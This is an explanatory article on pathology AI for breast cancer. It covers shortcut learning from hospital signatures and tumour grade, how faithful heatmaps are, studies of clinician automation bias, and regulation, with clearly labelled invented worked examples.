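Cross-validation splits patients into groups called folds and holds out each fold in turn for testing. Usually each hospital has patients in every fold, so the model is tested on slides from hospitals that were also in its training data. Howard and colleagues instead put all of a hospital's patients in the same fold. They used an optimisation program to group the hospitals so that each fold had a similar share of patients with the property of interest.

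Across 58 properties in the six cancers, keeping hospitals together lowered the AUROC by an average of 0.069. Of the 56 properties that models could predict with ordinary cross-validation, 20 were no longer detectable.

In breast cancer, the largest drop described was for genetic ancestry, where the AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.507, about the same as guessing. The network had apparently used the hospital as a substitute for ancestry. The University of Chicago was the only hospital where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. On its slides, networks trained with ordinary cross-validation mislabelled more tissue from patients of European ancestry as African, although only three patients there had European ancestry.

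Predictions of receptor status were much less affected. The AUROC fell only slightly for ER and PR and showed no difference for HER2. Predictions of *TP53* mutations and of lobular versus ductal cancer also held up. Hospital signatures are therefore unlikely to explain most of the success in predicting receptor status, at least for the networks in this study.

A fall in accuracy may also reflect real differences between patient populations, so the comparison doesn't measure shortcuts alone. The comparison can also hide a true association that occurs at only one hospital. Still, anyone who sees a heatmap of a TCGA model should ask whether the model's accuracy was measured on hospitals left out of training, since the map won't show this.

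### Do current encoders remove the signature?

Pathology foundation models train on far more varied slides, but their embeddings still encode where a slide came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten encoders on patches of five cancers, including breast cancer, from five sources in TCGA. A simple classifier using UNI2's embeddings identified the source with 96% accuracy and the cancer type with 75%.

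The researchers also examined cases where a classifier confused breast and colon cancer. The classifier labelled each patch by its most similar training patches, so they could see which ones had caused an error. If the source made no difference, a fifth of these misleading patches would have come from the same source as the misclassified patch. With the encoder Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading patches came from the same source.

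*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 20 encoders and 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in all 20 encoders. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, classifiers could identify the hospital from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model had associated with normal tissue. Correcting the embeddings reduced such errors but did not eliminate them.

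*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that the presence of hospital information in an embedding doesn't prove that a model uses it. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do by varying how closely the label matched the hospital in training. The training sets ranged from a balanced mix, with the same proportion of each class at both hospitals, to a complete split, with each of the two classes coming from a different hospital. The test slides always had the balanced mix, so a model that relied on the hospital would lose accuracy.

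Accuracy generally fell as the match became closer on CAMELYON16, ductal versus lobular breast cancer, and skin and lung slides. The encoder made a large difference. On the ductal versus lobular task, attention models averaged 89% balanced accuracy with CONCH and 67% with UNI2 across all levels of matching. This average is a rough guide to robustness because it also depends on how accurate a model is without any bias, and the task had only 39 lobular slides.

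Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a statistical method that removes average differences between hospitals from the embeddings. It lowered the score in 34 of 48 combinations of encoder, aggregator and dataset, including most of the breast cancer ones. The correction probably removed useful information along with the hospital signature. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns of this risk, since hospital and scanner can correlate with real differences in disease severity.

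*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* proposes training the encoder further on patches that show the same tissue with different stains and scanners. This seems safer than adjusting hospital averages, because the biology is identical across matching patches. But it addresses only technical differences, and a model can also use the tumour's biology as a shortcut.

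### A model that uses only grade

High-grade tumours are more often ER-negative, so a model can predict ER status from grade alone. Suppose a model calls every high-grade tumour ER-negative and every other tumour ER-positive. The table gives invented results for 200 tumours.

| | Low or intermediate grade: model predicts ER-positive | High grade: model predicts ER-negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
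| ER-positive by IHC | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| ER-negative by IHC | 6 | 34 | 40 |

The sensitivity is 75% and the specificity 85%, so the balanced accuracy is 80%, and the AUROC is also 0.80. These figures would look respectable in a paper, even though the model has no information about the receptor beyond what grade provides.

The model's heatmap would also look convincing. The model measures irregular nuclei, dividing cells and missing tubules, all features of the tumour, so a faithful map highlights the tumour and leaves the fat pale. The map would do well in patch flipping, and removing the tumour would change the prediction. A method that names features would return "large, irregular nuclei", which pathologists already associate with ER-negative cancer. These results would all be correct without revealing the problem.

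Dividing the patients by grade reveals the shortcut. The model gives every high-grade tumour one score and every lower-grade tumour another, so its AUROC within each group is 0.5. It misclassifies all 40 high-grade ER-positive tumours and all six lower-grade ER-negative tumours.

The overall accuracy also depends on the hospital. Suppose another hospital has 100 ER-positive and 20 ER-negative tumours of low or intermediate grade, and 60 ER-positive and 20 ER-negative tumours of high grade. The same model would have a balanced accuracy of 56% there, because the link between grade and receptor status is weaker, even though the model and its maps have not changed.

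### Biomarkers that occur together

In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026), Dawood, Branson and colleagues looked for this problem in real models, in a study of 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. According to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026), their standard was an ideal model that predicts a biomarker only from that biomarker's own effects on the tissue, whereas a confounded model also relies on grade or on other mutations.

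They first measured which biomarkers tend to occur together or exclude each other, and found strong links in every cancer. They then divided the patients by a linked biomarker, by grade or by the number of mutations in the tumour, and measured how well models predicted the original biomarker within each group. Permutation tests, which repeatedly shuffle the data, showed how much the results might differ by chance.

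In bowel cancer, for example, microsatellite instability and mutations in the gene *BRAF* often occur together. Models' accuracy in predicting either one fell substantially when researchers held the other constant. The two call for different drugs, so a model that confuses them could lead a doctor to the wrong treatment even if its overall AUROC is high.

The breast cancer figures appear in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, which contains the researchers' replies to reviewers. For *TP53* mutations, the AUROC was 0.84 across all TCGA breast cancers but about 0.73 within grades. Some of this fall may instead be due to smaller training sets, because the researchers trained a new model for each grade. For ER status, the AUROC was 0.85 among 717 White patients and 0.66 among those with grade 1 tumours. Very few grade 1 tumours are ER-negative, so the 0.66 is probably imprecise.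 ER predictions were also significantly worse for tumours with *CDH1* mutations, which are more common in lobular cancer.

One reviewer asked whether the problem was specific to the study's models, an attention model and a model that links neighbouring patches in a graph. Dawood and colleagues added models based on TITAN, a foundation model that embeds whole slides, including one that predicted all the biomarkers together, and the pattern remained. Another reviewer suspected that differences between patient populations explained the results, so the researchers repeated the breast cancer analysis with White patients only. Age and sex differed little between patients with and without each biomarker, while grade differed much more.

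A model can perform worse on a second collection when the links change. One model for *TP53* mutations in endometrial cancer had an AUROC of 0.70 among high-grade tumours in TCGA, but 0.36 among those in CPTAC, another public collection. The researchers attribute the fall to mutations being less common in CPTAC's high-grade tumours. This can't be the full explanation, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common a mutation is. The tumours or the slides probably differed in other ways too.

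### How much do models add to grade?

Pathologists already grade almost every invasive breast cancer, so a model is useful only if it adds to what the grade shows. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, models in the Dawood study predicted some biomarkers with just over 80% accuracy, compared with about 75% for grade alone. These figures are not specific to breast cancer.

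The gain may be larger for ER status, since ReceptorNet outperformed a simple model based on grade and tumour type and still worked well among grade 3 tumours alone. The *TP53* models in the Dawood study also did clearly better than chance among tumours of the same grade. Real models seem to combine features linked to grade with other information, which may or may not be specific to the biomarker.

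Unusual tumour types can expose a model's reliance on common associations. *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* found that its models had mostly learned known links between tissue appearance and receptor status. But they classified most patches of mucinous cancer, in which the tumour cells produce mucus, as ER- and PR-negative, although these tumours are usually positive for both. The paper suggests this may be partly because the training data included too few mucinous tumours. A map of such a prediction could correctly highlight the tumour without giving a doctor any hint that the prediction was wrong.

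The ideal of a model that uses only a biomarker's own effects is hard to apply to breast cancer. If oestrogen receptor activity helps to keep a tumour well differentiated, then low grade is partly an effect of the receptor, and a model that uses grade to predict receptor status is partly using the receptor's own effects. An imperfect model that used only those effects might also do worse within a grade, because tumours of the same grade look more alike. A lower AUROC within grades therefore shows that the model depends on features linked to grade, but not that these features are unrelated to the receptor.

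### When a correlated feature is good enough

A prediction can be useful even if it doesn't rest on the right cause. Suppose a laboratory can afford only a limited number of IHC tests and uses the grade-only model to decide which of the 200 tumours to test first. By testing the 74 that the model classifies as ER-negative, it would find 34 of the 40 ER-negative tumours with 37% of the tests needed for all 200.

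The same model would be dangerous as a replacement for IHC. Of the 74 patients it classifies as ER-negative, 40 are positive and could miss out on hormone treatment. The six ER-negative patients it classifies as positive could receive a treatment that is unlikely to help them. Patients in both groups have a different receptor status from the one expected for their grade, so they would benefit most from a separate test.

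Using the model to decide which tumours to test first also works only while the correlation between grade and ER status holds. At the second hospital, testing the 80 high-grade tumours would find only 20 of the 40 ER-negative ones, hardly better than choosing tumours at random. Even at the first hospital, ranking tumours by the pathologist's grade would give the same list without a model.

Dawood and colleagues accept that current models can support triage, with caution. They told reviewers that a molecular test should confirm the result. They also see uses in research on old samples with too little tissue for further tests, in large drug-development studies and in generating hypotheses. One reviewer doubted that oncologists would accept a 90% accurate prediction of ER status when they can order IHC, and the researchers agreed that the models should not replace standard tests in routine care.

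They set no single AUROC threshold for a good enough model, because the threshold depends on how common the biomarker is and how harmful mistakes are. For triage, they ask for accuracy that is safe for that purpose and stable across grades. To replace a molecular test, a model would have to match it in prospective studies at several hospitals, with consistent results across patient subgroups.

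## How clinicians read heatmaps and how much weight to give them

A heatmap can affect a patient's treatment only through the people who look at it. In studies, doctors mostly welcome explanations, but the measured benefit to their decisions is small, and explanations have not protected them from a badly biased model. Little of this evidence comes from breast pathology, so the specialty matters when weighing each study.

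### What pathologists prefer

According to Manz, Bäcker and colleagues in *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI* (2025), Evans and colleagues found in *The explainability paradox* (2022) that pathologists prefer visual explanations, which match how they think and fit easily into their work. In *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (2023), Plass, Kargl and colleagues, a team that includes Evans, also conclude from that study that ambiguous explanations can encourage confirmation bias. They add that explanations should ideally be interactive, so that a pathologist can ask what the model would have predicted if the tissue had been different. An ordinary heatmap can't show this, but tools that remove and add tissue can.

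Manz and colleagues asked 15 pathologists in Augsburg to rate five heatmap methods on prostate biopsies that a model had graded. The pathologists completed 44 evaluations of 10 slides. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, came first in 66% of the evaluations, and plain Grad-CAM most often came second. These two methods, which colour broad areas, were more popular than the three that colour scattered pixels, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

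Grad-CAM ranked second even though a mistake had inverted its general map, so that it highlighted the wrong regions. This may have had little effect on the ranking, because each method also had separate maps for the individual tumour grades, and the pathologists preferred Grad-CAM's grade-specific maps to its general one in 33 of the 44 evaluations. Still, Grad-CAM beat three methods without this fault, so such ratings cannot replace a faithfulness test.

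In 29 of the evaluations, the pathologists agreed that the explanations were helpful, and in 27 that they made the AI more trustworthy. But the researchers had chosen slides that the model graded mostly correctly, so the study could not show whether the maps help pathologists notice the model's mistakes. The pathologists also found it hard to distinguish the model's grading from the explanation of it. The colour red confused some of them because they associated it with malignant tissue, while the maps used it for the areas rated most important to the model.

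A survey from general medical imaging suggests that physicians may want explanations from AI without being able to use them. Of the 33 physicians surveyed in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis. However, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across all the types of explanation tested.

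### Explanations of a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran the largest of these experiments, a randomised study in hospital medicine at the University of Michigan. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Malcom and Smith describe the study for a general audience in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

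Each participant first assessed two cases without AI, and their diagnoses were right 73% of the time. They then assessed six cases with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps of the X-rays. The table gives the change from the 73% baseline in percentage points.

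| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps reduced the clinicians' loss of accuracy by 2.3 points before rounding. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped, but even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points less accurate than with no AI.

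These heatmaps had a good chance of exposing the problem, because they highlighted irrelevant features such as the low bone density of older patients. If a breast cancer model predicted receptor status from grade, its map would highlight the tumour, so readers would see nothing wrong. However, the participants were not radiologists, and a pathologist who examines tissue every day may be quicker to notice that a map highlights the wrong structure.

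The way a system presents its explanation also affects how people respond to its advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study from sleep medicine, summarises earlier experiments. In one, radiologists who saw which features of the current image had mattered became more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice than those who saw typical examples. They were largely unaware of this influence. In another, users often followed wrong suggestions unless the software made them stop and think first.

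### Following wrong advice in pathology

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured it in 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 H&E images from two breast cancer collections and one bowel cancer collection. They first worked without AI, then repeated the task after a two-week break with the model's estimate, the cells it had detected and example images meant to explain its reasoning.

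AI assistance reduced the average error in the estimates from about 14 percentage points to 12. But it also affected whether participants judged that a sample had reached 25% tumour cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, a participant changed a correct or incorrect answer about this threshold to match the AI's. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38 new ones.

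The 38 new mistakes are 7% of the 560 assisted estimates, close to the 6% to 11% found in other specialties. Many of these estimates gave no opportunity for this kind of mistake, because the AI was right or the participant was already wrong, so the rate among the rest must be higher. But AI may not have caused all 38 mistakes, since people also change their minds without it, especially about a sample near the threshold. A second round without AI would have shown how often.

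Rosbach and colleagues also estimated how much the AI's number influenced the final answer:

final estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × own estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

Suppose a pathologist's own estimate is 20% and the AI's is 40%. Leaving out the constant, the final estimate is 11 + 17.6, or about 29%. The sample, which the pathologist had correctly placed below the threshold, is now above it. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this pull towards a number someone has just seen.

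Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. There were 19 harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it, but the countdown raised the average error in these cases from 19 to 28 percentage points. In the first report of the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) measured how far participants had moved towards the AI's number in these cases, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). The average was 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it.

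More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so confidence is a poor safeguard against over-reliance.

The explanations always appeared with the AI's estimate, so the experiment can't show whether they reduced or increased the bias. They didn't prevent it, even though a pathologist could look at whether a marked cell was a tumour cell, a direct check that a heatmap of oestrogen receptor status doesn't allow.

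### Studies with breast pathology readers

There is more evidence in breast pathology on AI assistance as a whole than on heatmaps. In *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation*, pathologists and medical students scored protein stains with and without AI. With AI, the pathologists' agreement on HER2 rose from a kappa of 0.46 to 1.00, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Their agreement on whether Ki-67 exceeded 15% rose from 79% to 100%, and the students' agreement rose from 50% to 94%.

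Consistent scores are valuable when treatment depends on a cutoff. But readers would also agree perfectly if they all adopted the software's score, whether it was right or wrong. The anchoring that Rosbach and colleagues measured makes this a real possibility. To rule it out, a study has to compare the assisted scores with an independent reference.

*AI for pathologists* tested software that finds metastases in lymph nodes and was trained on breast and colon cancer. The software reduced the average reading time per slide from 54.7 to 42.1 seconds. An antibody stain for tumour cells reduced it to 26.2 seconds, but staining costs money and delays the result. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (Van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) tested similar assistance in clinical practice, in a non-randomised trial at one hospital.

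To learn what a heatmap adds, researchers would have to give all readers the same predictions and randomise who also sees the map, as Jabbour and colleagues did. If the model predicts receptor status, the test set should include tumours it gets wrong, especially those whose receptor status is unusual for their grade.

### Can a map justify trust in a single prediction?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that, for decisions about individual patients, current explanation methods are unlikely to build trust among health workers, make decisions transparent or reduce bias, as people often hope they will. They recommend thorough validation instead, on both the developers' own data and data from elsewhere, and caution against making explainability a condition for clinical use.

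Doctors can conclude more from a heatmap than it shows. A pathologist who sees irregular nuclei highlighted on a slide that the model predicts is ER-negative will think of a reason for the prediction. That reason will sound convincing because it makes medical sense, even if the model didn't use it.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply to this and six other criticisms. They point out that the problem depends on the type of data. If an explanation of a prediction from health records lists a patient's body mass index and glucose level, a doctor knows what these mean and can judge whether they make sense as reasons. For images, they largely concede the point. They write that when a map highlights a kidney, we can't know whether the model has recognised the kidney or is responding to something else in the same place.

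They also argue more broadly that validation and explanation can be used together. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and their patients often differ from those in ordinary practice. An explanation can reveal an implausible model before anyone spends money on a trial, and a doctor who sees a strange reason can report it. People can misuse explanations, as they do p-values, but they say the remedy in both cases is better training rather than abandoning the method.

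The case for heatmaps of slides is strong for developers but weak for a doctor with one patient. Hägele and colleagues found that a heatmap can reveal a mark in the corner of the training images, which developers can then fix in the data. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues also accept that explanations can help examine a model in general. But neither side gives a doctor reason to trust an ER prediction just because its heatmap looks right.

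Heatmaps can also direct pathologists to tissue that deserves a second look. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, a study of stomach biopsies in the Welsh health service, shows a cancer that the original report had called a benign ulcer. The heatmap marked the area as probably malignant, and an antibody stain showed the tumour cells. A map can serve this purpose without being faithful to the model, as long as it leads the pathologist to the right place. One case isn't enough to tell how often such maps send pathologists to harmless tissue, but each false alarm takes only a little time to check.

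When a heatmap highlights an area as cancer, a pathologist can check it by looking at the tissue. To check a prediction of receptor status, they need an antibody stain, because they can't see the receptor in the highlighted nuclei.

### What a map on the tumour is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a finding should change someone's confidence. One first converts the confidence into odds, so that 80% becomes 4 to 1. The new odds are

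odds after = odds before × (share of sound models with the finding / share of shortcut models with the finding)

As an invented example, suppose a pathologist is 80% confident that a model for ER status is sound, meaning that it doesn't rely on a shortcut. Its heatmap highlights the tumour, which happens with 95% of sound models but also with 85% of shortcut models. The odds that the model is sound therefore rise from 4 to 4 × 0.95/0.85 = 4.47, a confidence of 82%. Now suppose the model is tested by removing tissue, and 90% of sound models pass this test but only 20% of shortcut models do. Starting again from 80%, a pass raises the odds to 4 × 0.90/0.20 = 18, a confidence of 95%.

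| Finding | Sound models | Shortcut models | Confidence, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map on the tumour | 95% | 85% | 82% |
| Map elsewhere | 5% | 15% | 57% |
| Removal test passed | 90% | 20% | 95% |
| Removal test failed | 10% | 80% | 33% |

In this example, a map that highlights the wrong tissue changes confidence in the model by 23 points, while one that highlights the tumour changes it by only 2. Heatmaps are therefore more useful for raising doubts about a model than for settling them. Most models with a misplaced map would still be sound, so a misplaced map justifies investigating the model but doesn't prove that it is faulty.

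If the pathologist applied the ratio of 0.95/0.85 again for each of ten slides, their confidence about the model would rise to 92%. But a model that relies on grade will highlight the tumour on nearly every slide, so the tenth map adds almost no evidence to the first. Regular users could easily become more confident this way without learning anything more about the model.

The removal test is so informative here only because the example assumes that most shortcuts lie outside the tumour. A model that uses tumour grade as a shortcut would pass as often as a sound model. If 90% of both kinds passed, confidence would stay at 80%, and only testing the model on tumours of the same grade could change it.

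Real data on how often maps highlight the right area for correct and incorrect predictions would be more useful than invented shares. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of bowel polyps seen during endoscopy, comes close to providing this. For all four algorithms tested, predictions were more accurate when the heatmap covered more of the polyp. The polyp is what the algorithm has to diagnose, so a map that misses it suggests that the algorithm missed it too. A model predicting ER status, however, can be wrong even when its map highlights the whole tumour.

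### What regulators ask for and what products display

Software that analyses slides for diagnosis counts as an in vitro diagnostic device in the European Union. Plass and colleagues wrote in 2023 that manufacturers had to provide evidence of scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance. Scientific validity means a proven link between the software's output and the patient's condition. Analytical performance means the output is accurate and reliable across the whole intended use, including different stains and scanners. Clinical performance means the product works when medical experts use it.

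None of these is a faithfulness test for heatmaps. Plass and colleagues argue that a manufacturer can't prove scientific validity for a black box, but this is their interpretation. A manufacturer could show statistically that the model's output is linked to disease, without explaining the model.

Plass and colleagues give two examples of how the demand for explanation might vary. The first is software that counts Ki-67-positive cells. It can mark each cell it has counted, and a pathologist can check the result because the link between Ki-67 and cell division is already established. The second is a model that predicts survival in bowel cancer. Experts who examined its results found that small groups of tumour cells next to fat indicated high risk, but Plass and colleagues say this finding would need independent studies in other patients. A model that predicts receptor status from an H&E slide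 is more like the second example because it relies on an indirect sign.

Other readings of European law are stricter. Manz and colleagues cite the EU's Medical Device Regulation as an example of a law that requires software to explain to the user why it proposes a procedure. Cinà and colleagues mention that the newer AI Act includes transparency requirements. In the United States, according to Malcom and Smith, the Food and Drug Administration had called for the logic of such models to be transparent or explainable in guidance issued by 2023, so that clinicians could review the reasoning. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues casts doubt on this safeguard. These descriptions date from 2023 to 2025, so a laboratory choosing a product needs to check the current rules.

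The displays of authorised products differ in what they mean. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* reviews several:

- Paige Prostate, authorised in the United States, marks areas that are likely to contain cancer.
- Visiopharm's software for lymph node metastases, which has the European CE-IVD mark, outlines suspicious areas in colours like those of a traffic light. The red outline marks the best balance between sensitivity and specificity.
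- MSIntuit, also CE-IVD marked, predicts microsatellite instability in bowel cancer and highlights the patches that contributed most to the prediction.

The displays for cancer detection show the model's prediction for each area, and a pathologist can confirm or reject each one by looking. These include the Visiopharm product, the only one on this list relevant to breast cancer. MSIntuit's map explains a molecular prediction that nobody can verify by eye. It often highlighted areas outside the tumour, and mucus, one of the features it associated with instability, also occurred in false positives.

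### Using a map in practice

A clinician first needs to know which method made the map. A signed map for the predicted class, such as one made with LRP, is more informative than attention weights, which have no sign. The supplier should also be able to say whether the software rescales the colours for each slide and, for a continuous score, what reference value separates red from blue. A clinician who can't get this information should ignore the map.

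A clinician can next ask whether anyone has measured the map's faithfulness for this model and this task. The best heatmap method depends on the model's design, so a good result for a different model isn't enough. The supplier should have compared the map with a random ranking of patches, using patch flipping or a similar test. Many published models would fail this check. *Synergistic H&E and IHC image analysis by AI predicts cancer biomarkers*, for example, presents attention maps as a guide to the decisions of a model that predicts the protein PD-L1 in breast cancer. It leaves a systematic evaluation by pathologists to future work, and even that would not measure faithfulness.

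Accuracy within subgroups deserves more weight than either answer. The supplier should report it separately for each tumour grade, for HER2-positive and HER2-negative tumours, and for hospitals that contributed no training slides. The number of patients in each subgroup also matters. If a model is right about 18 of 20 ER-negative grade 1 tumours, its accuracy is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. A laboratory should also test the model on its own slides before using it.

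Pathologists can protect themselves from anchoring by writing down their own assessment before they see the model's prediction or heatmap. This takes a few seconds and gives them an independent opinion to compare with the model's.

A map can seem to conflict with the prediction, for example when a model predicts that a tumour is ER-negative and the map highlights fat. The conflict may mean little if the map shows attention. In *Multiple Instance Learning for the Detection of Lymph Node and Omental Metastases*, a study of ovarian and related cancers, two pathologists found that the model generally assigned more attention to normal background tissue than to the metastases it was meant to detect. The conflict is more serious with a signed map of known faithfulness, because the model has probably relied on the highlighted tissue.

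Some developers give users a rule for when to doubt a prediction based on its heatmap. In *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning*, a breast ultrasound study, the heatmaps for wrong predictions looked different from those for correct ones. The researchers therefore advised radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heatmap focused beyond the edge of the tumour or was mostly blue. Such a rule is sensible when the developers have compared heatmaps for correct and wrong predictions from the same model. This one would be a bad rule for MSIntuit, which often highlights tissue outside the tumour.

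Without such data, a conflict is a reason to set the prediction aside, but not to assume the opposite. For example, a misplaced map on an "ER-negative" prediction doesn't show that the tumour is ER-positive.

For receptor status, the laboratory should order IHC whatever the model predicts, and use the model at most to decide which samples to stain first or send away. Once the stain is available, the H&E prediction may add nothing. The PD-L1 model had an AUROC of 0.866 with H&E images alone, 0.959 with the protein stain alone and 0.957 with both.

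Models can have a larger role where gene tests are expensive, provided that they have passed validation for that purpose. *Transformer-Based HER2 Scoring in Breast Cancer* describes a precedent, the second test for equivocal HER2 stains. Similarly, a laboratory could always order the gene test when the predicted score is near the cutoff, when the tumour belongs to a subgroup in which the model is less accurate, or when the map and prediction conflict.

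### One receptor-status case

In this invented case, a biopsy shows a grade 3 invasive cancer with a lot of connective tissue. Before opening the software, the pathologist notes that the tumour could well be ER-negative. The model gives a score of 0.91 for "ER-positive". Its heatmap is red over the connective tissue and pale over the cancer cells.

According to the supplier's documents, the map uses LRP and explains the score for "ER-positive". In patch flipping on this model, LRP did much better than a random ranking. The pathologist can therefore take the map seriously as a description of the model. The model seems to have based its prediction mainly on connective tissue.

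The documents also give the model's accuracy at a hospital outside the training data. Of all the tumours it called ER-positive there, 92% were. Of the 50 grade 3 tumours it called ER-positive, only 36 (72%) were. The lower figure applies to this patient, and a 28% risk of error is far too high for a decision about hormone treatment. The pathologist would have reached the same conclusion even if the map had been bright red over the cancer cells.

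The laboratory performs IHC, as it would have anyway. None of the cancer cell nuclei stain, but normal ducts on the same section do, which shows that the antibody worked. The tumour is ER-negative, and the oncologist plans treatment on that basis.

Afterwards, the laboratory uses the map to investigate the error. When a data scientist removes the connective tissue patches and reruns the model, the score falls from 0.91 to 0.40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen patches leaves the score at 0.90, so the connective tissue did cause the wrong prediction on this slide. The laboratory reports the case to the manufacturer and checks the model's predictions for other grade 3 tumours rich in connective tissue against their IHC results.
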